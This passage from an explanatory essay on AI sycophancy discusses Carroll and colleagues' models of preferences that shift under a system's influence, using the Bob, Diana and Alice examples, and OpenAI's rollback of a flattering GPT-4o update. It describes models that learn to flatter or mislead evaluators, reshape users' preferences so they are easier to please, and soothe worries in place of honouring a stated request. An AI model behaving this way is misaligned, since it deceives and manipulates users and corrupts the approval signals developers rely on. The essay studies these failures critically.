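| Never show the theories | 20 | −200 | 20 | 20 |
| Always show them | −200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Never showing the theories is best under Bob's initial preferences, and always showing them is best under his later ones. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. More feedback would give a more accurate account of Bob's preferences at each time, but it wouldn't settle which preferences should count.

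Three of the possible objectives differ only in whose reward function evaluates each step:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}, \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}, \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}$$

Here θ₀, θ_t and θ_H are the person's cognitive states at the start, at step t and at the end. Under the real-time objective, leaving Bob alone is best with two periods. With three, always showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so the best policy turns him into a believer. Under the final objective, this is the best policy even with one period, because the score is 100 if Bob becomes a believer and 10 if he doesn't.

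Carroll and colleagues say that standard RLHF for language models resembles the final objective, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has flattered or misled them, they are still flattered or misled when they judge it. The policy does not need to plan this, because training makes persuasive answers more probable whenever they receive higher rewards.

### Whose preferences should count

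Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a drawback in each. The table covers the case in which Bob starts with his original preferences and there are at least three periods.

| Whose preferences count | Result for Bob | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| His initial ones | Left alone | Keeps serving old preferences after he has had good reason to change them |
| His preferences at each moment | Becomes a believer | Rewards making people easier to please |
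| His final ones | Becomes a believer | Ignores what he wanted before the system influenced him |
| Those he would have had without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
| His preferences at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | Left alone | May rule out almost every useful action |
| His current ones, looking only one step ahead | Left alone | Limits what the system can do, and misses later harm |
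| One version chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make that choice |
| All versions, with action allowed only if none prefers inaction | Left alone | One objection can block any help |

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers as in Bob's case to describe a second one. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Some people would want the system to influence Diana, even if they think it should clearly leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the rewards and the effects of each action can distinguish the two cases, because the rewards and effects are the same in both.

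Relying on initial preferences does not always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him unhappy.

The real-time objective also requires a common scale for different versions of a person, just as max-min training requires one for different groups. Adding 100 to both of the believer's rewards would not change his choices, but over two periods it would raise the score for always showing him the theories from 0 to 100, above the score of 20 for leaving him alone.

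These examples show what can go wrong but don't establish how often it does. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers and assumed that the system knows them. OpenAI did not report that the GPT-4o update changed what users wanted, and users may have enjoyed praise just as much before it. Cheng and colleagues showed that a reply can change someone's view of a dispute, but not that this change caused the higher ratings.

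### The reply: better signals and better tests

The GPT-4o incident could be seen as an ordinary engineering failure. OpenAI had trained earlier versions of GPT-4o with user feedback, and it called the version it restored more balanced. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the new mix of rewards weakened its influence. A test for sycophancy might then have caught the problem. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

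*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is not a fixable bug and that no amount of preference data can solve it. According to the paper, a choice between two answers leaves out much of what evaluators value, but agreement with the user remains easy to detect and goes with higher ratings. The claim is plausible if developers only collect more data of the same kind, but it does not rule out using other signals, such as accuracy checks, to keep sycophancy low.

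The incident does show that developers need a standard other than user approval. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, that would have appeared as an improvement in these tests. The expert testers' doubts came from outside these measures, but such doubts are hard to act on. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd behaviour is common in new models and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong.

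OpenAI's own standard was its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated evaluation as an extension of its designers' judgement and overruled the users. This may have been right in this case, but it makes the company responsible for deciding when users' approval should not count.

By 2 May, OpenAI had restored the earlier version and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, OpenAI had promised more choice of personality, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

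Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should catch advice that people come to regret, such as the reassurance about leaving a flatmate without notice, but not influence that they come to approve of. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may instead learn to soothe her worries about her health. Alice would then eat badly but be satisfied with the assistant, so her long-term ratings would be high.
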